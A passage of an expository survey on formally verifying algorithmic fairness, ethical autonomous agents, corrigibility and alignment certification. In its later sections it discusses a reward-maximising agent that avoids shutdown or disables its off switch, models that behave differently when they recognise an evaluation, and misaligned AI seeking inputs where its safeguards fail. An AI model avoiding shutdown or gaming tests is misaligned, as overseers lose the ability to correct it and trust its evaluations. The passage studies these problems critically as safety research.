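At one chance in ten billion, though, this difference matters little in practice, because an error in the population model or the verifier's code is far more likely. Sampling also suits group parity much better than attribute independence. It will probably miss a line of code that affects one applicant in a million, but such a line hardly changes an approval rate.

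### Treating the population as random variables in a formula

Justicia, a tool by Ghosh and colleagues, translates the question into a stochastic satisfiability problem. In an ordinary satisfiability problem, the solver chooses the value of every variable. In the stochastic version, some variables are random, each with a stated probability of being true, and the solver computes the probability that the whole formula is true.

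Their example is a decision tree for health insurance that does not use age as an input. It approves fit applicants if their income passes a low threshold, and other applicants only if their income passes a high one. Among people over 40 in the model, 1 per cent are fit, 99 per cent pass the low threshold and 18 per cent pass the high one. Their approval rate is therefore 0.01 × 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.18, or about 19 per cent. For younger people the three figures are 82, 88 and 1 per cent, which gives an approval rate of about 72 per cent.

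A solver can find the most favoured combination of protected attributes without computing a rate for each one, if the formula lets it choose those attributes and treats everything else as random. A second formula finds the least favoured combination. On the Adult data, the ratio between the lowest and highest rates was about 0.9 for five racial groups. It fell to about 0.3 when Ghosh and colleagues divided people into 40 groups by race, sex and age. Proving parity for each attribute separately can therefore miss large differences between combinations.

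This table gives the times in seconds on four datasets, with a limit of 900. Logistic regression classifies by comparing a weighted sum of features with a threshold.

| Dataset and classifier | Justicia | FairSquare | VeriFair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ricci, decision tree | 0.1 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Ricci, logistic regression | 0.2 | Timed out | 2.2 |
| Titanic, decision tree | 0.1 | 16.0 | 1.2 |
| Titanic, logistic regression | 0.9 | Timed out | 0.8 |
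| COMPAS, decision tree | 0.1 | 36.9 | 15.9 |
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 0.2 | Timed out | 11.3 |
| Adult, decision tree | 0.2 | Timed out | 295.6 |
| Adult, logistic regression | 1.0 | Timed out | 61.1 |

Justicia gains this speed by simplifying the problem. It turns every feature into yes-or-no variables, so it divides incomes into bands, and its basic version treats the features within a group as independent. It handles decision trees, linear classifiers and logical formulas, but not deep networks. It also estimates the probabilities from data, so its answer is exact only for the population those estimates describe.

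Ghosh and colleagues report that FairSquare and VeriFair both gave a ratio of 0.99 for the insurance tree, although the true ratio is 0.26. This is hard to reconcile with the tools' guarantees. The most likely explanation is that the population model given to the tools left out the link between age and the other features, in which case 0.99 would be the correct ratio for that model.

### Later verifiers

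Sun, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks Against Group Fairness*, also use sampling, but to build a small model of the network's behaviour. It records how often inputs with a given feature lead to a given state of the hidden units, and how often that state leads to each decision. This helps locate the units responsible for a disparity, which estimating two rates alone can't do. By default the method samples all inputs evenly, so unless the user supplies a realistic distribution, the result describes possible forms rather than actual applicants. Ghosh, Basu and Meel (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Verification with Graphical Models*, replaced Justicia's treatment of linear classifiers with a method that represents correlations between features, and reported better accuracy and speed.

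Exact methods have also benefited from faster solvers. Vidal and Ferry report that the best solvers for mixed-integer linear programs became between a thousand and a million times faster from the early 2000s to 2026, partly because of better hardware, but they still call scalability an important challenge. Work from 2025 and 2026 checks or corrects programs while they are in use, which addresses a weakness that all the verifiers above share.

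### When the population changes

The 39 benchmark problems show how much a proof of group parity depends on the assumed population. The researchers derived three population models from the same data. VeriFair found all 13 classifiers fair under the model that treated every feature as independent of sex, but seven of the 13 were unfair under either of the two models that included correlations.

Even a correct model of the population goes out of date, partly because people respond to the program. Applicants may learn the income threshold and find ways to report just above it. People who can't get a loan may earn less as a result, which lowers the incomes of the next year's applicants. A proof based on last year's population doesn't cover either change.

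One reply is to prove parity for a whole set of populations. Suppose the lending program approves 60 and 50 per cent of the two groups, and up to 1 per cent of each group may be replaced by different people. In the worst case the rates become 61 and 49 per cent, a ratio of 0.803, so the program passes the four-fifths rule for every population in the set. If up to 2 per cent may be replaced, the worst case is 62 and 48 per cent, and the program fails with a ratio of 0.774. A program that only just passes can fail after a very small change. This kind of proof doesn't require a forecast of how people will change, but someone has to decide how much change to allow.

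The second reply is to keep checking the system while it is in use. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025), one of a series of papers by Thomas Henzinger and colleagues, describes monitors that observe a system's decisions and estimate how fair they are. Bastani and colleagues point out that VeriFair can also do this, using real applicants instead of simulated ones. With this approach, an unfair program may be in use for some time before the monitor detects the unfairness.

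If a lender receives 100 applications a week from each group, it takes five years to collect the 26,492 per group that Hoeffding's inequality requires for a margin of 0.01. A margin of 0.05 requires 1,060 per group, or about 11 weeks of applications. A monitor that uses five years of data precisely estimates the average approval rate over those years, but the current rate may be quite different.

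A monitor can also measure the fairness of the actual sequence of decisions, which proofs about a fixed population leave out. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025) consider this kind of fairness in *Algorithmic Fairness*. Suppose an online platform tosses a fair coin to choose which of two companies' advertisements to show each visitor. In the long run each company gets half of the visitors, but after ten visitors there is a 34 per cent chance that one company's share is outside 40 to 60 per cent. After 100 visitors the chance is still about 3.5 per cent.

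### Shields that change decisions

Unlike a monitor, a fairness shield can reverse a decision before the applicant receives it. The simplest kind leaves most decisions alone and intervenes only when the next one would push the observed rates out of the permitted range. Whenever the rates reach the edge of that range, the shield alone determines the decision.

In *Energy Shields for Fairness*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) propose a gentler design. After each decision, their shield calculates the difference between the groups' approval rates so far. A bowl-shaped "energy function" turns this difference into a probability, which is zero at the bottom of the bowl and rises on either side. The shield reverses the next decision with that probability, but only if the decision would move the difference away from the bottom.

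The designer can choose the function so that the difference settles at a target. Take the lending program with approval rates of 60 per cent in group A and 33 per cent in group B, and a target of zero. The original difference *d* is 4/15, and the shield must reverse unfavourable decisions with probability *d*/(1 + *d*) = 4/19, or about 21 per cent, when the difference is zero. It then withdraws 21 per cent of the approvals in group A and approves 21 per cent of the applicants rejected in group B. Both approval rates settle at about 47 per cent. (The bottom of the bowl has to lie slightly beyond the target, since the shield doesn't intervene at the bottom.)

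The drawback is that 13 of every 100 applicants from group A lose a loan that the program had approved, while 14 of every 100 from group B gain one. The shield doesn't use their incomes, so an applicant who earns 90 is as likely to lose a loan as one who earns 40.

Cano and colleagues prove that, in the long term, the difference converges to the target with probability 1, provided the groups' original approval rates stay fixed. They also prove that, in the short term, the difference stays within a wider range with high probability. For the two advertisers, with a target of 50 per cent and a range from 40 to 60 per cent, the chance of being outside the range after *t* visitors is at most 2*e*^(−*t*/3200), which falls below 1 per cent only after about 17,000 visitors. Because this bound is cautious, they calculate the probabilities for the early period exactly instead.

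If the underlying probabilities change unpredictably, the shares may never converge, but Cano and colleagues prove that a steep enough energy function still keeps the advertisers' long-run shares within a range. To keep them between 40 and 60 per cent, the shield must reverse 40 per cent of the decisions that favour the leading company whenever its share reaches 60 per cent. The result holds however the probabilities change, so it answers the objection about changing populations more fully than a proof for a small set of populations. However, the theorem covers only two competing options, not the approval rates of two groups.

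The experiments used 18 classifiers trained on the Adult, German and COMPAS data. The researchers compared the energy shield with two earlier shields from 2025, StaticFair and Dynamic. All three had to keep the difference in approval rates within 0.15, and the energy shield also aimed for a long-term difference of at most 0.075. These are the averages over the 18 classifiers:

| Shield | Difference after a third of the run | Difference at the end | Decisions changed per 500 people |
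|---|---|---|---|
| Energy shield | 0.043 | 0.026 | 24.7 |
| StaticFair | 0.045 | 0.036 | 23.5 |
| Dynamic | 0.072 | 0.072 | 5.9 |

The energy shield achieved the smallest difference by changing about 5 per cent of decisions, against about 1 per cent for Dynamic. The number of changes ranged from fewer than one per 500 decisions for one of the German classifiers to 41 for another. The comparison somewhat favours the energy shield, because only it had the stricter target. Dynamic met its own target, on average, with a quarter of the changes.

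A lender that uses such a shield gives up attribute independence. Two applicants with the same income can get different decisions depending on their group and on who applied before them.

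## Proving that an autonomous agent follows ethical rules

An autonomous agent, such as the software that controls an unmanned aircraft, keeps choosing actions as its situation changes, whereas a lending program gives one answer per applicant. Sometimes every action available to the agent breaks a rule, so its specification must determine which violation is preferable in those cases, as well as forbid bad actions.

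### An aircraft that chooses the least bad plan

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues built an agent of this kind, called Ethan, in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*. They separated the component that makes high-level decisions from the software that steers the aircraft. The decision component stores beliefs, goals and plans, and its ordinary plans follow the Rules of the Air, which also bind human pilots. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), the design assumes that testing or verification has already shown that ordinary operation is ethical.

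If no ordinary plan is available or all have failed, the agent gets alternatives from a route planner. The planner labels each one with the ethical concerns it might violate. Every concern has a rank, and a higher rank means a more serious violation. The agent compares two plans by their most serious violations, and if those are equally serious, it compares the less serious ones.

The team devised three test cases with the help of a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot. Ranks can be compared only within the same case.

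| Situation | Plan | Ranks of the concerns at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes fail on the runway | **Turn left, into the runway lights** | 2, 1 |
| | Turn right, towards a member of staff | 3, 1 |
| | Continue, towards a manned aircraft | 4 |
| An aircraft approaches head-on, and turning right has not helped | **Turn left, against the rules** | 2 |
| | Return to base, risking a collision with an aircraft | 4 |
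| | Make an emergency landing | 4, 3, 2 |
| Fuel is low, with no safe landing site | **Land on an empty public road** | 4, 2 |
| | Land in a field with power lines | 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| | Land in a field with people | 5, 2 |

The agent's first choice is in bold. In the head-on case, the other aircraft matches the left turn, so the agent successfully tries the next best plan, returning to base.

### What the model checker proved

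A model checker checks every way a system can behave for violations of its specification. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) explains that some model checkers work on a simplified model of the system, while others follow all executions of the actual program. Dennis and colleagues used AJPF, a tool of the second type. It is still in use, and *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends it because it checks the code that the agent will run, but does so beforehand and therefore doesn't slow the agent down.

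The team checked the head-on case. They let the other aircraft appear or disappear at any point and let each plan succeed or fail, so the model checker covered every order in which the agent might try the plans. The specification had one part for each of the four concerns. Each part required that whenever the agent's chosen plan put that concern at risk, every untried plan would put at risk either the same concern or a listed one at least as serious. The model checker proved all four parts. Each proof covered 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds on a desktop computer.

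Rice's theorem, including its version for robots, does not rule out this check, because the check covers a single agent with finitely many combinations of beliefs and plans. But an agent with many beliefs may have too many combinations to check in practice, a problem known as state explosion, and Dennis and colleagues leave open how well the method scales.

The four properties also don't guarantee that the agent always picks the best plan. Suppose the left turn has failed, and the agent makes an emergency landing instead of returning to base. Both plans risk a collision with an aircraft, but the landing also endangers objects on the ground and breaks a low-flying rule. All four properties would still hold, because both plans share the most serious concern, the collision. Dennis and colleagues note that proving further properties of the same kind can establish that the agent always chooses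 the most ethical option.

Even proving a complete set of such properties would show only that the agent's choice is right given its beliefs. If a sensor misses the member of staff beside the runway, or the planner labels a route wrongly, the aircraft may hit someone even though the proof is valid. The prototype used routines written by hand for each case instead of a real planner, so nobody tested whether a real planner would produce correct labels. The proof also doesn't show that the least bad plan will have a good outcome.

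The ranking can be wrong too. The paper's printed code for the brake failure numbers the four concerns in reverse, ranking damage to the agent's own aircraft as the most serious and a collision with a manned aircraft as the least. This is presumably a slip, since the agent reportedly turned left. An agent running the printed code would continue towards the manned aircraft, and a model checker could still prove that it always follows its ranking.

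Also checking concrete consequences of the ranking can catch such errors. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024), a later account of the aircraft work, reports that model checking confirmed that the aircraft would land on a public road only if no empty field was available. People can judge whether they agree with that behavior without studying the ranks.

### Proving that an action is permitted

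Another approach requires the robot to prove that an action is permissible before taking it. Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) propose this method in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, with an example set in intensive care. People choose an ethical code and write it in a deontic logic, which has symbols for "obligatory", "permitted" and "forbidden".

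Here is a simple proof of this kind about a hospital robot:

1. The ethical code makes it obligatory that the patient keeps breathing.
2. If the robot switches off the ventilator, the patient necessarily stops breathing.
3. So if the patient keeps breathing, the robot has necessarily left the ventilator on.
4. Whatever necessarily follows from meeting an obligation is also obligatory. So the robot must leave the ventilator on, and switching it off is forbidden.

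A machine can check each step, and an English translation would explain the decision to the hospital's staff. But the second step is a medical claim that the proof assumes. If the patient can breathe unaided, the proof is still valid but its conclusion may be false.

A robot that acts only when it has proved an action permissible resembles a sound but incomplete verifier. It may refuse a permissible action because it can't find a proof in time, and in a hospital, doing nothing can be the worst choice.

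Conflicting duties cause a more serious problem. Suppose the code requires the robot to ventilate every patient who needs it, but two patients need the only ventilator. In standard deontic logic, it follows that the robot both must and must not ventilate the first patient. Since anything can be derived from a contradiction in ordinary logic, the robot could prove that any action is permissible. Ethan doesn't have this problem because its ranking lets the agent violate an ethical concern when every alternative is worse.

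Ghosh and Smith (2025) combine deontic logic with model checking in *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*. They automatically build a model of an autonomous system from its obligatory, permissible and forbidden actions, then use a model checker to answer questions about how the system can behave over time.

### Rules, consequences and the cost of finding the right act

A verifier can check whether a plan obeys "never switch off a ventilator" by reading the plan's steps alone, but judging the plan by its consequences also requires predicting what those steps will lead to. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* applies program model checking to a "consequence engine", a component that makes such predictions. This kind of proof can show that the robot picks the action with the best predicted outcome, but not that the predictions are accurate.

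Ethan's concerns are mostly about outcomes, such as collisions, but it treats them like rules, checking whether a plan risks such an outcome and ignoring how likely or how large the harm is. It would therefore choose a plan that is certain to destroy a power line over one with a one-in-a-million risk of hitting a person. An agent that weighed probabilities could avoid this, but a proof about its choices would depend on those probabilities, just as a proof of group parity depends on the population model.

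Weighing consequences can also take far too much computation. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, illustrates this with a salad bar. If each ingredient's taste is independent of the others, a customer can take everything that tastes good. But if ingredients can spoil each other, the customer may have to consider every combination. Thirty ingredients have about 1.07 billion combinations, and checking one per second would take 34 years. A charity deciding which of 30 projects to support faces the same difficulty if the projects can help or hinder one another.

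Stenseke finds that most of the problems posed by consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics are intractable and some are undecidable, and concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible". Consequentialist agents have to compare many plans and infer causes from uncertain evidence. Agents that follow rules avoid some of this work, but they have to interpret general rules and work out what they imply. Agents that acquire virtues from experience need computation to learn them.

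That conclusion applies to machines that find the best act in every case. It doesn't rule out machines that act acceptably most of the time, and Stenseke discusses this trade-off between optimal and efficient decisions. The same limits may apply to people. If they do, a moral theory can't reasonably require anyone to solve problems that would take decades.

The difficulty of finding the right act is different from the difficulty of verifying an agent. For example, a program could try all the charity's combinations and keep the best one found so far. The proof that it finds the best combination is short, because after every step the stored combination is at least as good as all those already tried, but running the program could take 34 years. By contrast, the railway software that Englert and colleagues constructed runs quickly but is impossible to verify in general.

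### Does the halting problem stop machines from being moral?

Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, argues that machines that learn their moral principles from data can't be moral agents. The paper's example is a military drone committed to destroying military targets, minimising collateral damage and respecting international law. The drone has locked onto an airbase when civilians gather there, and it must decide whether to abort. If its calculation never ends, it strikes the base without having decided to.

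The argument has four steps:

1. A moral agent must be able to reach a new decision in all circumstances, and in time.
2. A machine answers a moral question by running a computation.
3. Because of the halting problem, no "Moral Checking Machine" can determine with certainty whether this computation will finish.
4. So nobody can guarantee that the machine will always decide, and it is not a moral agent.

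The requirement that a moral agent always reach a decision is very strict. People faint, panic and hesitate until it is too late, but we usually still consider them moral agents. Passamonti claims that a human operator would always decide, even if the decision was to continue, but offers no evidence.

Treating the machine's moral reasoning as a computation is reasonable, although Passamonti assumes rather than proves that moral questions can be put in this form. The third step is mistaken because undecidability doesn't rule out a proof about this particular drone. An ordinary neural network always halts, and if the drone deliberates in a loop, the designer can add a timer that aborts the mission unless the drone decides within two seconds.

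Passamonti singles out machines that learn from data because what they have learned is inscrutable. This makes it hard to predict which answer a network will give, but not whether it will answer, because the number of operations depends on the network's design and not on what it learned.

The last step is also mistaken because what a machine does is different from what people can prove about it. A drone that always decided in time would meet Passamonti's requirement even if nobody could prove that it would.

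If the argument worked, it would probably exclude people too. If human reasoning is a computation, the halting problem applies to it. If it isn't, the theorem doesn't apply, but people might still fail to reach some decisions. The argument is sound only as engineering advice. A machine with no limit on how long it deliberates might fail to act in time, so its designer should prove that it stops deliberating and choose a safe default.

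### An agent that accepts correction

A designer can aim for corrigibility, the disposition to accept correction and shutdown, instead of making an agent follow a whole moral theory. An agent that simply maximises reward may lack this disposition. If shutdown means zero reward from then on, avoiding shutdown is the better choice whenever the agent expects to earn more than that by continuing.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves that a different reward leads to corrigible behaviour in a simple game. An assistant with a proposed action can wait for a human's approval, act without approval, which disables the off switch, or shut itself down. If it waits, the human either approves the action or shuts the assistant down. The assistant maximises a weighted sum of five scores. The example weights in the table meet Nayebi's conditions if the task score lies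 between −1 and 1 and the impact score is either 0 or −1.

| Score | How the assistant earns it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | 1 for waiting, −1 for acting without approval or shutting itself down | 7 |
| Switch access | 0 if the off switch stays as likely to work, less if not | 5 |
| Truthfulness | 1 if all its messages are true, −1 if any is false | 4 |
| Low impact | 0 if it preserves other options, −1 if not | 3 |
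| Task | How useful the result is | 1 |

An assistant that waits gets at least 7 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −1, even if everything else goes as badly as possible. One that doesn't wait gets at most −7 + 4 + 1 = −2. Waiting is therefore always better. Similar comparisons show that, under the best policy, the assistant also tells the truth and has as little impact as possible, and only then considers the task.

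The proof holds however well informed or rational the human is. But the result follows almost directly from the design, since the largest weight rewards waiting, and the rules of the game ensure that a human's command to shut down takes effect. It is harder to build a real system that maximises these scores. Nayebi suggests approximations for language models, such as tests of factual accuracy for the truthfulness score.

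Corrigible behaviour can still be harmful. In one of Nayebi's examples, the action is worth −2 and shutting down is worth −1, but the human approves everything. The assistant waits for approval, gets it and takes the action, even though shutting down would be less harmful. To prove that the human benefits on average, Nayebi has to assume that the human shuts the assistant down whenever its action is expected to be worse than shutdown, and that shutdown itself does no harm on average.

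Real systems only approximate these scores. For a single round, Nayebi proves that the probability of acting without approval, lying or having an avoidable impact is at most

(*c* + 4*m*) × (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃).

Here *c* is how far the assistant's policy falls short of the best possible total score, *m* is the largest error in the learned total, and the Δs are safety margins calculated from the weights. For the weights in the table, the margins are 1, 3 and 1. If *c* and *m* are both 0.001, the probability of failure is at most about 1.2 per cent.

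However, *m* has to cover every possible situation. The paper's abstract describes the error as a mean-squared error, which is an average. A network with a tiny average error can still be badly wrong in a rare situation, so testing on typical cases doesn't establish the bound.

The guarantee is much weaker over several rounds. The assistant then multiplies rewards *t* rounds ahead by *γ*^*t*, where the discount factor *γ* is below 1. The proof requires each safety margin to be greater than 2*Mγ*/(1 − *γ*), where *M* is the sum of the four safety weights and the most that the task can add to one round's total. The margin for low impact can't exceed the weight on low impact, and *M* is more than four times that weight because the other three safety weights are larger. So *γ* must be below 1/9, and a reward three rounds ahead counts for less than 1/700 of an immediate one. Nayebi states in an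 appendix that suitable weights exist for *γ* up to 1/3 in the best case, but that limit is too high.

For larger values of *γ*, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards (limiting their size). This can't help if *γ* is 1/2 or more, because the difference between two scores in one round is at most 2*M*, which is then no larger than the required margin, whatever *M* is. Agents that plan far ahead need *γ* close to 1.

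The bound on failures also grows quickly with the number of rounds. Weights of 21, 12, 11, 10 and 1 meet all the conditions for *γ* = 0.05, but over ten rounds the bound is about 600 billion times the combined error. A mistake in the tenth round barely affects the discounted total, so an almost optimal assistant can still make one.

Nayebi's other results for several rounds are also weak. One limits the gradual loss of human control, measured from 0 to 1, provided none of the failures above occurs. Over ten rounds, it shows only that the loss has at most a 98.8 per cent chance of exceeding one-half. Another is meant to guarantee that the human benefits overall, but its condition can be met only if there are no errors and every safe round is expected to be as useful as possible.

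These guarantees all apply to an agent that has the five scores. If attackers may have changed the agent, no algorithm can determine in every case whether it will ever violate corrigibility. Nayebi proves this with an idling agent similar to the robots in Wiedermann and van Leeuwen's proof.

Limiting the number of steps makes the question decidable, but answering it may still take too much computation. If an agent makes random choices, a randomized algorithm very probably cannot determine in polynomial time whether the probability of a violation within those steps is exactly zero, although Nayebi states that one can. Consider an agent that picks a random answer to a 3-SAT puzzle and violates a rule if the answer is correct. The probability of a violation is zero exactly when the puzzle has no solution, so such an algorithm would solve 3-SAT, and with it every problem in NP, in polynomial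 time.

An auditor can get weaker evidence than a proof by sampling. If 3,000 independent runs produce no violation, the auditor can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the probability of a violation is below 0.1 per cent per run, provided the test runs resemble those in actual use.

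## Whether alignment of an AI system can be certified

An AI system is aligned, loosely speaking, if it acts according to human intentions or values. Several recent papers examine whether this can be proved. They treat alignment as a property of the system's outputs that must hold for every input the system could receive, including inputs no tester has thought of. They also assume that the property has already been stated exactly, which sets aside the difficulty of specifying human values.

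### Agarwal's trilemma

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that no verifier of alignment can be sound, complete and tractable at once. An alignment objective gives every system a score from 0 to 1, and a system is aligned if its score is at least 1 minus some tolerance. Tractability is measured against the size of the system's parameters. The argument has three steps:

1. A sound and complete verifier can't be tractable. For feedforward networks, which have no loops, Agarwal derives this from the NP-completeness of verifying ReLU networks, assuming that P ≠ NP. For architectures that can carry out any computation, Rice's theorem makes the question undecidable.
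2. A sound and tractable verifier can't be complete. It has time to try only finitely many inputs, and some aligned system gives the same outputs on all of them as some misaligned one. The verifier must treat the two alike, so if it never certifies a misaligned system, it rejects the aligned one as well.
3. A complete and tractable verifier can't be sound, for the same reason. It has to certify the aligned system, so it also certifies the misaligned one.

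(Agarwal's stated assumption is only that the two systems have different scores, but the proof needs one to be aligned and the other not. A slightly stronger assumption would fix this.)

The paper's example is a family of simple systems. Each has a threshold θ between 0 and 1, receives a number *x* between 0 and 1, and outputs 1 if *x* is greater than θ and 0 otherwise. A system is aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95 per cent of the inputs, so θ must be at most 0.05. The system with θ = 0.04 is aligned and the one with θ = 0.06 is not, but their outputs differ only for inputs between 0.04 and 0.06. If an auditor tests the inputs 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, both systems output 1 every time. A sound auditor must then reject both, and every other aligned system in the family, because they all give the same outputs on these inputs.

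Agarwal generalises this to *n* queries. The queries divide the range from 0 to 1 into *n* + 1 gaps, at least one of which is at least 1/(*n* + 1) wide. If the cutoff for alignment is in the middle of that gap, systems with thresholds in the lower half are aligned and those in the upper half are not, but all of them answer the queries identically. A sound verifier therefore rejects aligned systems whose thresholds span at least 1/(2(*n* + 1)). For nine queries this is 0.05, as in the example.

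Any two of the three properties are achievable together:

| Properties | Example | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | An SMT solver such as Reluplex | Can take exponential time |
| Sound and tractable | Passing ranges of inputs through a network to bound its output | Leaves some aligned systems uncertified |
| Complete and tractable | Approving every system | Certifies misaligned systems |

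Agarwal also puts reward scores and benchmark tests in the last row, but these are complete only relative to the score, because an aligned system could do badly on a particular test.

### Queries and parameters

The second step assumes that the verifier has only black-box access, meaning it can learn about a system only by running it. A verifier with white-box access can read θ and compare it with 0.05, and this check is sound, complete and fast. Agarwal's definition of a verifier doesn't limit it to queries, so the theorem is broader than what its proof establishes.

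Even a black-box auditor can do much better than the bound suggests. If the auditor knows that the cutoff is 0.05, one query at *x* = 0.05 is enough for almost every system. An output of 1 means that θ is below 0.05, so the system is aligned. An output of 0 means that θ is 0.05 or more, so the auditor rejects the system, which is a mistake only if θ is exactly 0.05. The bound excludes this strategy because it assumes that the cutoff is chosen after the queries, so the auditor has to test without knowing the standard.

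The proof of the bound also assumes that the auditor chooses all the queries in advance. An auditor who instead halves the remaining range after each answer locates θ to within 1/512 after nine queries. Whatever the cutoff, this auditor misses aligned systems over a range of at most about 0.002 rather than 0.05.

A proof that the second step holds for white-box verifiers, which read a network's weights, would also prove that P ≠ NP. If P = NP, some polynomial-time algorithm could verify ReLU networks from their weights, and it would be both sound and complete. Agarwal claims that the barrier from finite evidence would remain even if P = NP, but this is impossible for white-box verifiers.

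Agarwal's experiment illustrates how much a verifier gains from access to the weights. Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs are between 0.5 and 1. By using the weights to pass ranges of inputs through the network, Agarwal proved that it does so for boxes covering up to 49 per cent of that region. Each box contains infinitely many inputs, so no finite list of outputs could have proved this.

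The method failed on the whole region, where the lowest output it could guarantee was 0.0002. Agarwal takes this to confirm the second step, but the bounds may have been loose, or the network may break the rule somewhere. An exact method could quickly show whether it does, because 32 hidden units divide a two-dimensional input space into at most 529 regions, and the network is linear on each.

The first step is too broad in a different way, because Agarwal applies it to any non-trivial alignment property, meaning one that some systems have and others lack. "The output on input 0.5 is at least 0.5" is such a property, and running a feedforward network once is enough to check it. The problem becomes hard when the specification covers a large set of inputs. Agarwal accepts that undecidability doesn't apply to deployed language models, so only the hardness result is relevant to them.

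The trilemma still holds for specifications of that kind. Each of the three steps concludes that no verifier has all three properties, so one valid proof is enough. The first step proves this for ReLU networks and linear specifications if P ≠ NP. This is the familiar worst-case result about network verification, and it does not show whether any particular system is hard to certify.

The second step remains a serious limit on audits that rely on queries alone. Language models can vary in far more ways than a single threshold can, so two of them can agree on every test and differ almost anywhere else. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about models that can recognise an evaluation. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, an outside auditor who can only send prompts is not helped by further tests that the model also recognises.

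According to *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026), no fixed verifier of any kind can certify every compliant case once the cases are complex enough. The paper recommends certificates for individual cases instead.

Agarwal's advice, which doesn't depend on the disputed proof, is that anyone making a safety claim should state which of the three properties it gives up and what the remaining guarantee does and doesn't cover. For example, OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was 82 per cent less likely than GPT-3.5 to produce disallowed content. Agarwal accepts the figure as a description of the test prompts, but points out that it sets no limit on the model's behaviour with other prompts.

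### Finite hardware and self-modification

Gumbau Mezquita reaches the same trilemma from Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which is about statements that are true of all finite structures. A structure here could be a computer with a certain amount of memory, together with its surroundings. The theorem follows from the undecidability of the halting problem, because the statement "this structure is not a complete record of machine M running until it halts" is true of all finite structures exactly when M never halts.

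As with Rice's theorem, individual statements can still be proved, and a developer who needs a certificate for one machine can ignore the others. Gumbau Mezquita replies that a system that can improve itself might move to a configuration nobody has checked.

Gumbau Mezquita argues that checking even one fixed structure is PSPACE-hard in the worst case if the specification language is rich enough. PSPACE contains the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, including everything in NP. If P ≠ PSPACE, no polynomial-time method works for all such specifications. That assumption doesn't rule out every method faster than exponential, though the paper claims it does.

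The more original part of the paper is about systems that rewrite themselves. An update rule takes the text of a program and returns the text of its next version. Gumbau Mezquita proves that for some update rules, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the update preserves its status as safe or unsafe. Gumbau Mezquita then concludes that no algorithm can decide whether a system already known to be safe will stay safe after the update. On this view, only systems whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate.

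That conclusion doesn't follow, and the paper's example is a counterexample. In it, a program is "safe" if it answers every input, and the update produces a program that answers at most one input, the number 0. The next version is therefore never safe, so anyone who knows that the current version is safe can predict, without any calculation, that the update will make it unsafe. The undecidable question is whether the current version is safe.

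A different update rule would support a weaker conclusion. Suppose the next version searches for an input to which the current version answers "no", and gives no answers until it finds one. Predicting whether the next version will answer every input then requires knowing whether the current version ever answers "no", which is undecidable even for programs that always answer.

But some systems can keep changing without losing their certificate. The wrapper described earlier, for example, turns every approval of an income below 20 into a rejection. The lender can retrain the network inside it every night, and the complete system will still obey the rule, provided that the retraining can't alter the wrapper. Gumbau Mezquita accepts restrictions of this kind, and also suggests halting the system for a new check after every change. The paper rightly treats the restrictions as a loss of generality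 and the halts as a loss of availability, but a lender may gladly accept either.

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a second AI can't solve the problem by supervising the first. A supervisor able to judge a general system would have to be equally general, so it would need its own supervisor, and so on without end. A weaker supervisor would miss violations outside the limited behaviour it observes. The argument again assumes that the supervisor can only observe behaviour. If the supervised system must supply a proof, the supervisor only has to check it, which a much simpler program can do.

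### The Alignment Trap

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) gives five arguments that safe and highly capable AI is impossible. The argument about verification is that checking whether a system is safe on every input is coNP-complete. coNP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "no" has short evidence, in this case an input that leads to harm. Equivalently, deciding whether a harmful input exists is NP-complete.

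Yao extends the theorem to systems that may make a few errors, as long as the permitted error rate is below the smallest possible rate above zero. But a permitted rate that low allows no errors, so this is the same problem again. Yao also claims that the theorem covers a realistic standard for high-impact systems, one error in a billion, whenever the system is sufficiently complex. In fact, the theorem covers that standard only when the system is simple. If a system has 20 yes-or-no inputs and all combinations are equally common, one bad combination gives an error rate of about one in a million, so the standard permits none. With 60 inputs, the standard permits more than a billion bad combinations, and the theorem no longer applies.

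Calculating the exact error rate would still be a hard counting problem, but an auditor could estimate it by sampling. Three billion independent runs without an error would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below one in a billion. At 1,000 decisions per second, the speed in Yao's example, this takes about 35 days. The test inputs would have to resemble those in actual use, and the system would have to behave the same way during the test as it does in use.

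Another of the five arguments is that safe systems have "measure zero" among all possible settings of a network's parameters, so a random choice would never produce one. This is hard to reconcile with Yao's experiment, in which 186 of 50,000 random policies (0.372 per cent) met the safety threshold. The claim also fails for simple rules, because a network that rejects every loan by a wide margin will still do so after any sufficiently small change to its weights.

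Yao defends worst-case analysis by arguing that a capable AI system pursuing the wrong goal might deliberately seek out the rare inputs on which its safeguards fail. Programmers often tolerate an algorithm that is slow in rare cases, but this risk is a good reason to demand guarantees that cover every input. It is not evidence that the system is hard to verify, because the complexity results concern the worst-case system, and a proof about an easily verified system covers its worst inputs too.

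### How much a certificate can support

Großmann cites Agarwal and Yao and describes their results as worst-case limits, but still considers them relevant because a general guarantee has to cover rare and difficult cases. Großmann's main conclusion is that society shouldn't rely on a one-time certificate for its safety.

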